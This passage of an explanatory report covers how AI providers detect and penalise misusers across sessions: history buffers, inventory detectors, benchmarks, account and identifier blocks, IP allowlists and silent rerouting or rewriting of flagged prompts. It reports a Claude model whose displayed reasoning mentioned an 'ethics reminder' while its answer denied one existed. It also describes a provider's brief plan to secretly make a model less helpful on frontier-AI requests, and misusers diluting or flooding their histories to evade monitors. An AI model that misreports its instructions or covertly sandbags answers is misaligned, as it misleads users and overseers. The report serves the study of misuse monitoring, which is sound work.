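3. When a new prompt arrives, a language model acting as a judge reads the buffer, from the most to the least suspicious prompt, and labels the user harmful or benign.
4. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

The researchers simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the much smaller Llama Guard, which they had trained for the task, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Evidently, the judge must also be able to detect how the stored prompts are connected. The design has fairly low overhead, since it needs one extra model call per prompt and a little storage for each user.

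The results look much weaker as a basis for penalties. The next table gives each detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, when it is set to catch 90% of the harmful cases.

| Share of a misuser's prompts that are harmful | Precision, judging single prompts | Precision, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
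| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The buffer holds up far better than single-prompt checks as dilution increases. Part of the gap may arise because the single-prompt column counts prompts while the buffer column counts users. Dilution reduces the share of harmful prompts but not the share of misusers, which would explain why the single-prompt figures fall roughly in step with the share of harmful prompts.

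Either way, more than four in five of the buffer's flags were wrong at this setting. A stricter setting would produce fewer wrong flags but miss more misusers. The share of correct flags would be lower in a real service if misusers are rarer there than in the simulation, which seems very likely. Brown and colleagues conclude that a misuser who adds enough harmless prompts can still drive up the false alarms of every classifier they tested.

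Another concern is that the buffer has no decay, so a user's 30 most suspicious prompts stay in it until more suspicious ones replace them. At a 1% false-flag rate, an innocent person who has sent 3,000 prompts would have a buffer full of false flags. A good judge might still detect that these prompts are unrelated, but the experiments stopped at 400 prompts, so they didn't test this.

Like any record of a user's requests, the buffer works only if the user's identifier stays the same. Brown and colleagues accept that a user could split the work across several accounts, but argue that this takes effort and may look unusual.

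### Keeping an inventory of what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman's system, *Magnet* (2026), keeps a list of what each user has obtained from the model. They object to storing only the most suspicious messages because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. For example, a login page is harmless until the same person has a deceptive email to go with it.

Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. For phishing, which means tricking people into giving up their passwords, these might be a form that captures login details, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model marks which components appear in the assistant's answers. The result is a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each listed component.

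Magnet merges these strings with a logical OR, so a digit in the user's inventory is 1 if it was 1 in any session. For example, a user whose first session gives 100 and whose second gives 010 has an inventory of 110. Repeated components and unrelated sessions don't change the inventory. Magnet flags the user once the inventory covers a set fraction of the components for any one attack. A reviewer might then see that the user has two of the three components of phishing, which is much easier to check than a score of 0.8.

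Magnet processes only the model's answers because people can easily lie about their purpose in a prompt. This makes it harder to fool, but it also discards honest explanations, so a security tester hired to send fake phishing emails to a company's staff would build the same inventory as a criminal. Isak and Dressman suggest treating intent as a separate signal that a provider can combine with the inventory.

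An evaluation compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session alone, and the other, based on Azarafrooz's work, kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks and judged them together. The innocent scenarios came from real ChatGPT conversations and from failed attempts to carry out attacks. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector catches, and F1 is an average of precision and recall that drops sharply if either is low.

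| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

These results strongly support the view that a provider should look across sessions, but they are only weak evidence that Magnet is the best way to do it. The percentages fit a test set of 168 attacks and 168 innocent histories. If that was the test set, Magnet caught 126 attacks and the 20-message detector caught 121, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

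Isak and Dressman also tried flooding the history with copies of one session to push other evidence out of the 20-message store. With 25 copies, the 20-message detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Results with fewer copies were erratic, and with 15 copies the 20-message detector did better than Magnet (71% against 62%). Magnet's design should still make it less vulnerable to flooding, because it ignores duplicates.

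High F1 scores can overstate how well a monitor would work in practice, because test sets contain a much higher proportion of misuse than real traffic does. So instead of F1, Pramod and colleagues report the share of misuse a monitor catches while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of harmless conversations.

Judging from the figures, Magnet wrongly flagged six of the 168 innocent histories, or 3.6%. If one user in 10,000 is a misuser, only about one flag in 480 would be correct at that error rate. The error rate for ordinary users may be lower, since failed attacks probably look more suspicious than most people's chats. But it would have to be far lower for a flag from Magnet alone to justify a ban.

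Magnet never removes a component from an inventory, so it can catch someone who spreads an attack over a year, but an innocent person's inventory can also only grow. Suppose each of a web developer's sessions has a 1% chance of producing each of the three phishing components. After 200 sessions, about 65% of such developers would have all three. The researchers found that adding harmless sessions to attack histories made little difference to detection, but that test does not measure how fast innocent users' inventories fill up.

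Isak and Dressman also acknowledge that their design can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken into components, and that their experiments covered just two kinds of harm. They note that the design assumes each attacker uses a single user ID and does not adapt, and they leave attackers with multiple accounts to future work.

### Other tests across sessions

Few benchmarks test detection across sessions. One is Azarafrooz's CSTM-Bench, which contains 26 attacks and the 28 innocent scenarios described earlier. In the original version, every attack had at least one session that looked suspicious by itself. For the harder version, a language model reworded those sessions, which left 12 of the 26 attacks with no session that looked suspicious by itself.

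Azarafrooz used the same Claude model as the judge throughout and varied what it was given to read.

| What the judge reads | Attacks caught, original version | Attacks caught, harder version | False alarms, routine work | False alarms, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Every message from every session | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
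| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

With the complete history, the judge raised fewer false alarms than with one session at a time, but it also caught slightly fewer attacks, even though the history fit easily within the model's context window. It did best overall with a short selection from the history. This supports the idea behind Brown and colleagues' buffer and suggests that a provider may not need to give its judge every user's full history.

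The benchmark is too small to show much more than that. With 14 scenarios, a detector could have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 20% and still have a reasonable chance of raising no false alarms. Azarafrooz, who works at the security company Intrinsec AI, describes the benchmark as a first step and calls for larger ones that use models from several companies. The sessions are also already grouped, so the benchmark does not test whether a provider could link them.

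The timing of a flag also matters. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first flag comes between the AI's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful task. They apply this standard within single conversations, but it would also make sense for reputation scores. A score that crosses the threshold after the requester has everything they need is too late to prevent the harm, though it can still support a ban.

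### Stricter filters for repeat violators

Even good scores are often wrong about individuals, so a provider may prefer a mild measure that it can undo. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes one, called enhanced safety filters. Normally, when detection models flag a prompt as harmful, safety filters may block the model's response. For users who repeatedly break the rules, the company may temporarily make the detection models more sensitive. It removes the extra sensitivity after a period with few or no violations.

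Bayes' rule supports this approach. In the earlier example, one flag on an unknown user gives a 0.9% chance of misuse. If a user's history has raised the chance of misuse to 1% before the flag, the same flag raises it to about 48%, so it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence against that user.

Innocent users can have difficulty getting enhanced filters lifted, because a more sensitive filter also produces more false flags. Suppose an innocent user sends 50 prompts a week, and Anthropic lifts the enhanced filters after a week with at most one flag. (The company does not give its actual rule, so these numbers are invented.) At a false-flag rate of 1%, the user has a 91% chance of passing in any week. If the enhanced filters raise the rate to 5%, the chance drops to 28%, so the filters would help to prolong the restriction.

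Anthropic could avoid this by using the stricter setting to decide what to block and the ordinary setting to decide when to lift the restriction. The phrase "no or few violations" at least suggests Anthropic doesn't expect a perfect record. It also acknowledges that the filters sometimes flag harmless requests and miss harmful ones, which matters because it lists repeated violations among its reasons for banning an account.

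### How long a record should last

Decay protects people from being penalized for old mistakes, but it also helps misusers who space out their violations. With a half-life of 30 days, someone who gets one flag every 30 days never has more than the equivalent of two new flags (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If the provider counts only flags, as in the first calculation, this person's score never exceeds 45%. Without decay, it would reach 99% at the third flag.

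An innocent person who sends ten prompts a day, with a false-flag rate of 1%, would have a score equivalent to about 4.3 new flags on average. That person would usually have a worse score than the patient misuser. Changing the half-life cannot fix this, because a longer one raises both scores and a shorter one lowers both. The provider has to consider the number of unflagged prompts or look at what the flagged ones contain.

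Different kinds of evidence could also reasonably fade at different speeds. An unreviewed automated flag could lose most of its weight within weeks. A serious violation that a human reviewer has confirmed could count for a year or more, because it is much less likely to be a mistake. A score should also expire once its identifier may have passed to someone else, which can happen in as little as a day for a home IP address.

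A provider can store a record long after it has stopped having much effect on a user's score. Anthropic says its storage limits of two years for flagged chats and seven years for classification scores also apply to its commercial customers. With a half-life of 90 days, a flag would keep about 6% of its weight after one year and 0.4% after two. Scoring alone would therefore be a poor reason to keep records for seven years, unless Anthropic uses a much longer half-life or doesn't reduce the weight over time. The records could have other uses, such as investigating patterns of misuse discovered late.

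Under an earlier policy, Anthropic kept classification scores for seven years for all products, whether or not a chat was flagged. The current rule is better for privacy, but a provider that keeps only the scores of flagged chats could end up with older records that show people's flags without the harmless requests that put them in proportion. Keeping a monthly count of each account's unflagged requests would prevent this without storing any of the text.

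## Blocking a session, a user, an organisation or an address

A provider that decides to act on a user's record must also decide how widely to act. Ending a conversation affects one person briefly, while blocking an IP address can cut off a whole office. This section uses OpenAI as its example because the company has published enough about its measures. The table lists only the measures a user can notice, roughly from narrowest to widest.

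| Measure | What triggers it | What the user sees | How long it lasts | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a ChatGPT conversation | Concerns about violence | The conversation ends | Not stated | Not stated |
| Delaying or stopping a response | The request or response, or the account's recent activity | A wait, then either the answer or "This content can't be shown" | One response, or a temporary period of no fixed length | It ends by itself once recent activity looks safe |
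| Suspending or closing an account | Breaches of the rules, especially serious or repeated ones | A notice, usually by email | A limited period, or permanently | OpenAI, after an appeal |
| Blocking one end user of a business | A high-confidence violation | Whatever the business shows; its software gets an "identifier blocked" error | Indefinitely | Nobody at present |
| Suspending a business, or one of its users, over cybersecurity | Suspicious activity above a threshold | A "cyber_policy" error | Seven days | OpenAI support can end it early |
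| Removing a business's access to GPT-5 | High-risk requests that continue after a warning | Every request fails | Not stated | Not stated |
| Blocking an IP address | Suspicious activity, which can include VPN use or a high-risk location | "Sorry, you have been blocked" | Until the suspicious activity stops | It ends by itself |

### Delays, rate limits and suspensions

Ending a conversation mainly helps against attempts that build up over many messages, because a new conversation starts without most of those messages. The user can try again unless the provider also restricts the account.

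Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a slow check could catch a harmful answer only after the user has read part of it. When OpenAI suspects a violation, it may hold back the text until an extra check has finished. If the answer fails that check, the user gets none of it. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers with zero data retention may instead get an error partway through an answer.

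These delays become a restriction on the person when OpenAI checks every request from an account with a lot of recent risky activity. OpenAI gives no standard duration, because new risky requests extend the period. It planned to apply the checks across ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, so activity in one could slow the other. Users can give a response a thumbs-down if they think the check was a mistake, but this doesn't immediately end the delays.

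A rate limit caps how many requests someone can send in a given period. In the earlier example, someone making 200 tries had about an 87% chance of getting a forbidden request past the classifier. A limit of ten tries a day wouldn't change that chance, but it would spread the tries over 20 days and give the provider much longer to notice them. OpenAI's published list of responses to suspected abuse includes delays and blocks, but not lower rate limits.

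OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes milder measures than account suspension for most cases: warning the user, blocking the response or preventing the user from sharing the chat. OpenAI reserves bans for egregious behaviour, but it also says in its overview of account penalties that it may permanently close an account if violations continue after a warning. The overview doesn't specify how many violations lead to a suspension or how long one usually lasts.

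### How a business makes a safety identifier

An account ban works only on someone who signed up with OpenAI. To block one user of another company's app, OpenAI needs a safety identifier, which the business makes as follows:

1. The business takes something stable about the user, such as a username, an email address or an internal user number.
2. It runs this through a hash function. A common one, SHA-256, turns any text into a string that is usually written as 64 characters.
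3. It attaches the string to each of that user's requests, in a field called `safety_identifier`. According to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, this field replaces an older one called `user`.
4. When the user returns, the string is the same, so OpenAI can add any new flags to the existing record.

The identifier chosen in the first step affects how well a block works. If the business hashes email addresses, a blocked user who deletes their account and signs up again with the same address gets the same label and stays blocked, but a user who changes their address gets a new label. If it uses internal user numbers, the label stays the same when a user changes their email address but not when they open a new account. A hash function gives unrelated results for maria@example.com and Maria@example.com, so a business should convert addresses to lower case before hashing them.

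Hashing an email address does not fully hide it, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches. Two businesses that hash the same address in the same way will also send OpenAI the same label, which could let OpenAI connect a person's activity in both apps. A business can prevent this by mixing a secret value into the hash, although OpenAI doesn't suggest this in its instructions.

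Labels also don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces for text, images and live voice. If a business labels a person's text requests but forgets to label their voice requests, the record of that person's requests will be incomplete.

### A block that OpenAI cannot undo

After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the safety identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with that identifier fails. OpenAI says it may currently restrict or block identifiers for risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". It used the same sentence in an earlier version of the page, when the code examples still featured GPT-5.4 mini, so the inability to unblock identifiers doesn't seem to be a brief technical problem.

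OpenAI's rules for cybersecurity are much milder than its rules for biology. It describes the loss of access as temporary, says human review and warnings come before it restricts a single user, and lets customers ask support to restore access before the seven days are up. It acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research. The same presumably happens with legitimate biology research, but a biologist whose identifier OpenAI wrongly blocks has no equivalent remedy.

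OpenAI doesn't define "high confidence" in its guidance or say whether a person reviews the case before a permanent block. If it required 99% confidence and its estimates were accurate, about ten of every 1,000 identifiers it blocked would belong to innocent people. Many of these people would have no OpenAI account, and some might not know that the app they use relies on OpenAI. OpenAI can send notices about an identifier to the business that runs the app, so whether the user learns the reason depends on that business.

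The business creates the labels, so it could give a wrongly blocked user a new one. OpenAI's guidance doesn't mention this option, and to OpenAI it would look just like ban evasion. A business that did it often could put its own access at risk. It would be better if OpenAI could lift these blocks itself, particularly as it already reverses mistaken bans on ChatGPT accounts.

### Why one user can cost a business its access

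If a business sends OpenAI no identifiers for its users, OpenAI can't restrict one user without restricting all of them. OpenAI says that for suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may suspend only the user concerned if the business sends identifiers, or the whole organisation if it doesn't.

If one of the homework helper's 50,000 pupils keeps asking about nerve agents, OpenAI can tell only which business the requests came from. It emails the business a warning, and the business usually has seven days to stop the requests. The business can find the pupil in its logs only if it recorded who sent each request. Otherwise, it may have to guess who the pupil is or switch off the whole service to keep its access.

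Innocent requests can add to the problem when they are flagged by mistake. If each pupil sends 20 requests a week, the business sends a million. Even at the 0.05% error rate of Anthropic's classifiers, 500 of those would be falsely flagged. A rule that only counted flags would be as unfair to large businesses as it is to heavy users. OpenAI may well adjust for volume or count only the most serious flags, but it doesn't publish its thresholds.

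One developer on OpenAI's forum, in *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, complained that OpenAI shuts developers off "with no information flow, no dialog". The developer thought the model should refuse users' bad requests and the business should be left alone. The complaint about information overstates the problem under OpenAI's current policy, in which OpenAI promises a warning email. Refusals alone would also let a persistent user keep trying. But the developer is right that the business is penalised for something another person did.

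Sending identifiers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. OpenAI warns that an organisation can still lose all its access after repeated violations, and tells businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. It relies on businesses for this because, when an app sends requests from its own servers, OpenAI receives the servers' IP address instead of the user's, and no information about the user's browser or device. If a blocked pupil signs up again and the helper creates a new label, OpenAI sees a new person with no history. Only the business can compare the new sign-up's email address, device or payment card with those of the old account.

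OpenAI advises businesses to make users register and log in, and says that linking to an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account may help. Requiring a credit card or an identity card further reduces the risk of misuse. These steps also put off honest users, so a business has to weigh lost sign-ups against the risk of losing access to the model. A free preview without a login offers the least protection, because a visitor identified only by a session ID could escape a block meant to be permanent by opening a private window.

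The threat of blocking the whole organisation also gives the business a reason to label users honestly. Without it, a business could create a new label for every request so that no label ever collected more than one flag, though OpenAI would still see the problem in the organisation's total number of flags.

### Shared identities at gateways

A gateway between the business and the AI provider can also keep user labels from reaching the provider. OpenRouter, one such gateway, asks businesses to send a label for each end user. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter combines the label with other information and sends a hashed version, so the provider never receives the original label.

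If a business sends no label, all its requests share one account-level identity when they reach the provider. OpenRouter warns that a block triggered by one end user can then affect the business's whole account. The account-level identity still separates one business from another, so a careless business is less likely to get others blocked.

Suppose a small company runs a legal chatbot and a writing tool through the same OpenRouter account, without labelling individual users. A user of the writing tool asks for help making a toxin, and the provider blocks the identity attached to the request. The provider may then also refuse requests from lawyers using the chatbot, because those requests have the same identity. If the company had labelled its users, the provider could have blocked only the person who asked about the toxin.

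Businesses can also register their end users with OpenRouter and mark some as inactive, but OpenRouter says this setting doesn't block requests. A business that wants to block a user has to do so in its own software.

The gateway Vercel instead forwards the business's label itself, and sends the same label if one provider is unavailable and the request goes to another. For one common type of request, it cuts the label off after 64 characters. A standard SHA-256 hash just fits, but if a business starts every label with the same long company name, the part that distinguishes its users could be cut off, merging them all again.

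### What Anthropic asks of developers

Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* gives developers broadly similar advice. It suggests that they consider assigning each user an ID, hashing any IDs they pass on, and requiring people to sign up before using Claude. Sending the IDs to Anthropic is optional. Anthropic also recommends storing an ID with every API call so that developers can later find a particular violation in their own systems.

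Anthropic leaves most of the enforcement against end users to the businesses that serve them. It suggests that these businesses warn, throttle or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules, and that those wanting the most thorough safeguards set up a team to review flagged prompts. Anthropic may suspend or terminate a business's own access if the business doesn't comply with Anthropic's terms.

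The companies differ mainly in how much they reveal about what happens next. OpenAI publishes error codes, a usual warning period and separate rules for businesses that send identifiers. Anthropic says only that IDs help it to "more precisely pinpoint violations". Vercel tells its customers that when a provider flags a user, the provider will act against that user's identifier instead of all the customer's traffic. Anthropic may do this in practice, but it doesn't promise to in its own guidance. A developer who relies on Claude should therefore send IDs but not assume that they will protect the rest of the business.

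### Blocks on IP addresses

AI providers disclose very little about blocking IP addresses. According to OpenAI's *Why am I getting "Sorry, you have been blocked" Error?*, the message can appear when Cloudflare, which filters traffic before it reaches OpenAI, detects suspicious activity. Using a VPN or connecting from an area considered high-risk can trigger a block. OpenAI advises people to turn off the VPN, connect from another location or wait, but it doesn't say how long a block lasts.

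Customers of a VPN share its addresses, so one customer's behaviour can affect how Cloudflare treats the others. In a forum thread called *Error*, a user reported that ChatGPT stopped working over NordVPN whichever country they chose, but worked as soon as they turned the VPN off. The user suspected a restriction on VPNs but also wondered about an attack on OpenAI's servers, and one report isn't enough to establish the cause.

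None of this shows that OpenAI blocks an IP address because someone there misused a model. Cloudflare may instead be reacting to unusual traffic, such as a program opening hundreds of connections a minute. OpenAI doesn't say whether it gives Cloudflare the addresses of banned users, or whether a block covers one address or a whole range. Anthropic collects users' IP addresses but doesn't mention IP blocks in its page on user safety or in its advice to developers.

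OpenAI uses connection details for account security. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a suspicious activity alert* tells users who contact support about an alert to say whether they were using a VPN, a proxy or Private Relay, Apple's tool for hiding an IP address. Sharing an account can also trigger these alerts. The alerts are mainly meant to protect an account's owner from intruders, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI punishes misuse.

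Providers have a good reason to keep some details secret, since banned users could stay below a published threshold. That reason applies much less to how long a block lasts. OpenAI's own troubleshooting advice already includes the easiest way around a block, which is to change location.

### Restrictions by country

Providers also restrict access by location, regardless of what people ask the model. OpenAI publishes a list of countries and territories where it supports its API. Using the API from anywhere else, or offering access to people there, may lead to a block or suspension.

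These rules can block people who have done nothing unusual. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, customers from supported countries may have trouble logging in while they travel, and the error sometimes continues after they return home. OpenAI suggests clearing cookies or opening a private window, which implies that the check relies on data stored in the browser as well as the current IP address. OpenAI also blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country.

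A business can have trouble finding out which of its requests broke the rules. In 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* described a developer whom OpenAI had warned about traffic from unsupported regions. The developer used several API keys for different projects and didn't know how to tell which keys the traffic came from.

### Lists of approved addresses

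An allowlist blocks every IP address except those on it. Businesses mostly use allowlists to protect themselves, because a stolen API key then won't work from another network.

OpenAI's *IP allowlist* describes how an API customer can restrict access to a list of approved IP addresses. The list can have up to 50 entries, each of which is a single address or a range, such as 203.0.113.0/24, which contains 256 addresses. A request from any other address fails with the error "ip_not_authorized", even if it has a valid key. The customer can apply a list to one project or to the whole organisation, and a project's own list replaces the organisation's.

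Companies can similarly choose to limit their staff's chatbot access to listed IP addresses, according to OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting*. Anthropic warns that employees could lose access if their company forgets to list one of its offices or VPNs.

Shared addresses are less of a problem for an allowlist than for a blocklist. Blocking an address shared by 200 households cuts off all of them, whereas approving it doesn't let the other households send requests without the customer's key.

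OpenAI's required allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber is the default for API access, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical for cybersecurity, one step above GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it rates High.

OpenAI also forbids organisations in the Daybreak programme from reselling access, passing on outsiders' requests or using the models in products for customers. This avoids the problem of anonymous end users, because every request should come from the organisation's own staff. An allowlist can't enforce the rule by itself, because a stranger's request forwarded by an approved server still arrives from an approved address.

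Anthropic controls access to its equivalent programme mainly by user. Its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the security measures required for the two higher tiers. These include background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic, but not a list of approved source addresses. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users in one tier and 25 in the other, and may withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

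Exceeding the user limits can also cause an organisation-wide block. In the Claude Console, where businesses manage their API use, every administrator counts towards the limit. If an organisation goes over it, Anthropic suspends the programme's special access in every workspace, including compliant ones. Unlike a business with a blocked safety identifier, the organisation can fix this itself by removing the extra users.

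## Rewriting a flagged user's prompts without telling them

Instead of blocking or delaying a suspect request, which the user can notice, a provider can silently rewrite it. This means changing the prompt, or adding instructions to it, before it reaches the model and without telling the user. The answer looks normal but may be vaguer, more cautious or worse. A provider can get much the same result by secretly altering the model instead.

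### Where a provider can intervene

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to design the software for training a very large AI model, and a classifier flags the request. The provider could edit the prompt, for example to ask for a general overview instead of a design, and the model would answer the edited prompt rather than the one the user wrote.

The provider could also leave the user's words unchanged and add instructions to the system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* lists the core instructions for its Claude apps. It shows how conversations normally start, but not whether Anthropic added a line to a particular conversation after flagging the user.

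A third method changes the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. To make a steering vector, researchers typically run the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as detailed and vague answers. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference, *v*, is a direction from detailed towards vague. While the model writes an answer, the provider adds a multiple of *v* to the activations *h*:

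*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength. At zero the model behaves normally, and a larger value pushes its answers further towards vagueness.

A fourth method is parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which is extra training that adds or changes only a small share of a model's weights. In one common version, the provider keeps a table of weights *W* and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

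*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Because the addition is so small, a provider can apply it to only some requests.

Finally, the provider could pass the request to a different, less capable model.

Some of these changes are easier to discover than others. A model may repeat instructions added to its prompt, and the name of the model that answered may appear in a log. Steering vectors and fine-tuning add no text to the prompt, and the model's name can stay the same, so a user could infer them only from the quality of the answers, which also varies by chance.

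### What companies document and what users report

Anthropic has said since at least May 2025 that it may change users' prompts. According to its *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025), when a user's input breaks the rules, the company may automatically modify the request, issue a warning or, in serious cases, suspend or ban the user. Anthropic lists prompt modification among the enforcement measures for all its Claude models.

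Three months later, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gave more detail about a measure called response steering. If a classifier detects that someone may be trying to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt. Despite the name, this example uses added text, not steering vectors. Anthropic lists warnings and account termination separately, as responses to patterns of violations.

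Anthropic doesn't say in either document whether it tells the user about the change. Both describe a reaction to what someone has just typed, which is much narrower than a restriction on the person's account. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one request from a student who sends 20 a day. A change triggered by that request spoils one answer, but a change applied to the student's account for 30 days would affect 600, including answers about cooking or a medical test.

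Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes silently rewriting every later prompt from a flagged user. Anthropic's enhanced safety filters, which make detection more sensitive for repeat violators, could have a similar but weaker effect. If response steering relies on the same detection, these users' innocent prompts would trigger extra instructions more often. In the earlier example of a user who sends 50 prompts a week, raising the false-flag rate from 1% to 5% would increase the number of innocent prompts affected from one to five a fortnight. This is speculation, because Anthropic mentions only blocked responses when it describes these filters.

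The evidence from Claude users is weak too. In *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders* (2026), usize, a blogger who works on AI gateways, describes sending Claude the question "How are you?" spelled backwards, guessing that encoded text might set off an automated safeguard. Claude's displayed reasoning mentioned an "ethics reminder" that seemed to have triggered automatically, but its answer denied that any such reminder existed. This would fit response steering, but a model's displayed reasoning is not a log of what the provider's software did, and models often get facts about their own instructions wrong. Even if the reminder was real, the strange prompt alone could have triggered it, regardless of the account's history.

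In the clearest example of a change that follows the user, OpenAI swaps the model. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) announced in February that OpenAI might automatically send requests with elevated cybersecurity risk to an older model, GPT-5.2. The policy was public from the start, but users didn't necessarily know when it applied to them. A week later, a paying customer wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, that the tool had suddenly become slower and felt different. The customer turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered.

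In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted a statement that OpenAI planned to add notifications about the rerouting. This suggests that at least some users had not been notified.

The notices had arrived by April, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's documentation at the time. Vaughan adds that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests until the user got approval through its trusted access programme or the restriction expired. That user would get the weaker model even for help with the layout of a web page. This could plausibly happen to innocent people, because the classifier made some odd mistakes. Vaughan cites a developer it flagged during routine work on an app's interface, who hadn't asked anything about security.

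OpenAI is more open with users of its newer GPT-5.6 models. When extra safety checks cause a delay, users may be able to retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI says it "will not silently switch models through this control". That promise is welcome, but it applies only to the retry option.

| Change | What triggers it | Does the user know? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic modifies a request | Input that breaks the rules | Not stated | Company document |
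| Anthropic adds system-prompt instructions | A classifier's flag on a prompt | Not stated | Company document |
| Anthropic weakens Fable 5's help with frontier AI development | The topic of the request | No; Anthropic replaced this with a visible measure in June 2026 | Company document |
| OpenAI sends one request to GPT-5.2 | Signs of cybersecurity risk | Apparently not always at first; notices came later | Company documents for the switch, users for the missing notices |
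| OpenAI sends all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2 | Repeated flags | Yes, by April 2026 | Vaughan's summary of OpenAI's documentation |
| A provider silently rewrites all of a flagged user's later prompts | The user's record | No | Neither company describes doing this |

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. If a request seemed to involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the company used visible fallback, which means it answered with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

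Anthropic treated one other subject differently, "frontier LLM development", or work on building the most advanced language models. Its examples were systems for a model's initial training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of specialised AI chips. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the original card at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. According to the card, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less useful, for example by changing the prompt, applying a steering vector or using PEFT.

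Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The estimate covers all affected requests and doesn't separate out those from people doing nothing wrong.

The original card also included an assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This was hardly reassuring for the people affected, because an answer that seems helpful but is deliberately less useful is more misleading than a refusal.

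Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up rival developers whose models would pose similar risks without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic argued that enforcing this ban by technical means would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

The topic of a request triggered these limits, whatever the user's record. A university researcher with no previous flags would have got the same treatment as someone Anthropic had banned twice, and neither could have avoided the limits by opening a new account. This was part of the appeal because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom banning individual accounts is almost useless.

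### The objections and the reversal

Researchers noticed the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" is misaligned by definition. He said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for biology and cybersecurity. Because of this inconsistency, he suspected that the company was using safety to justify protecting its lead.

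Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about the effect on scientists who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

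Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic backed down. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, and so release the model quickly with very few false positives. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told reporters, and apologised.

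The 11 June revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the replacement. In the Claude apps, a flagged request about frontier development now goes to the latest Opus model, and the user gets a notice naming the model. In the main API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a machine-readable category. Developers can choose to have another model answer instead, and the response then records the switch.

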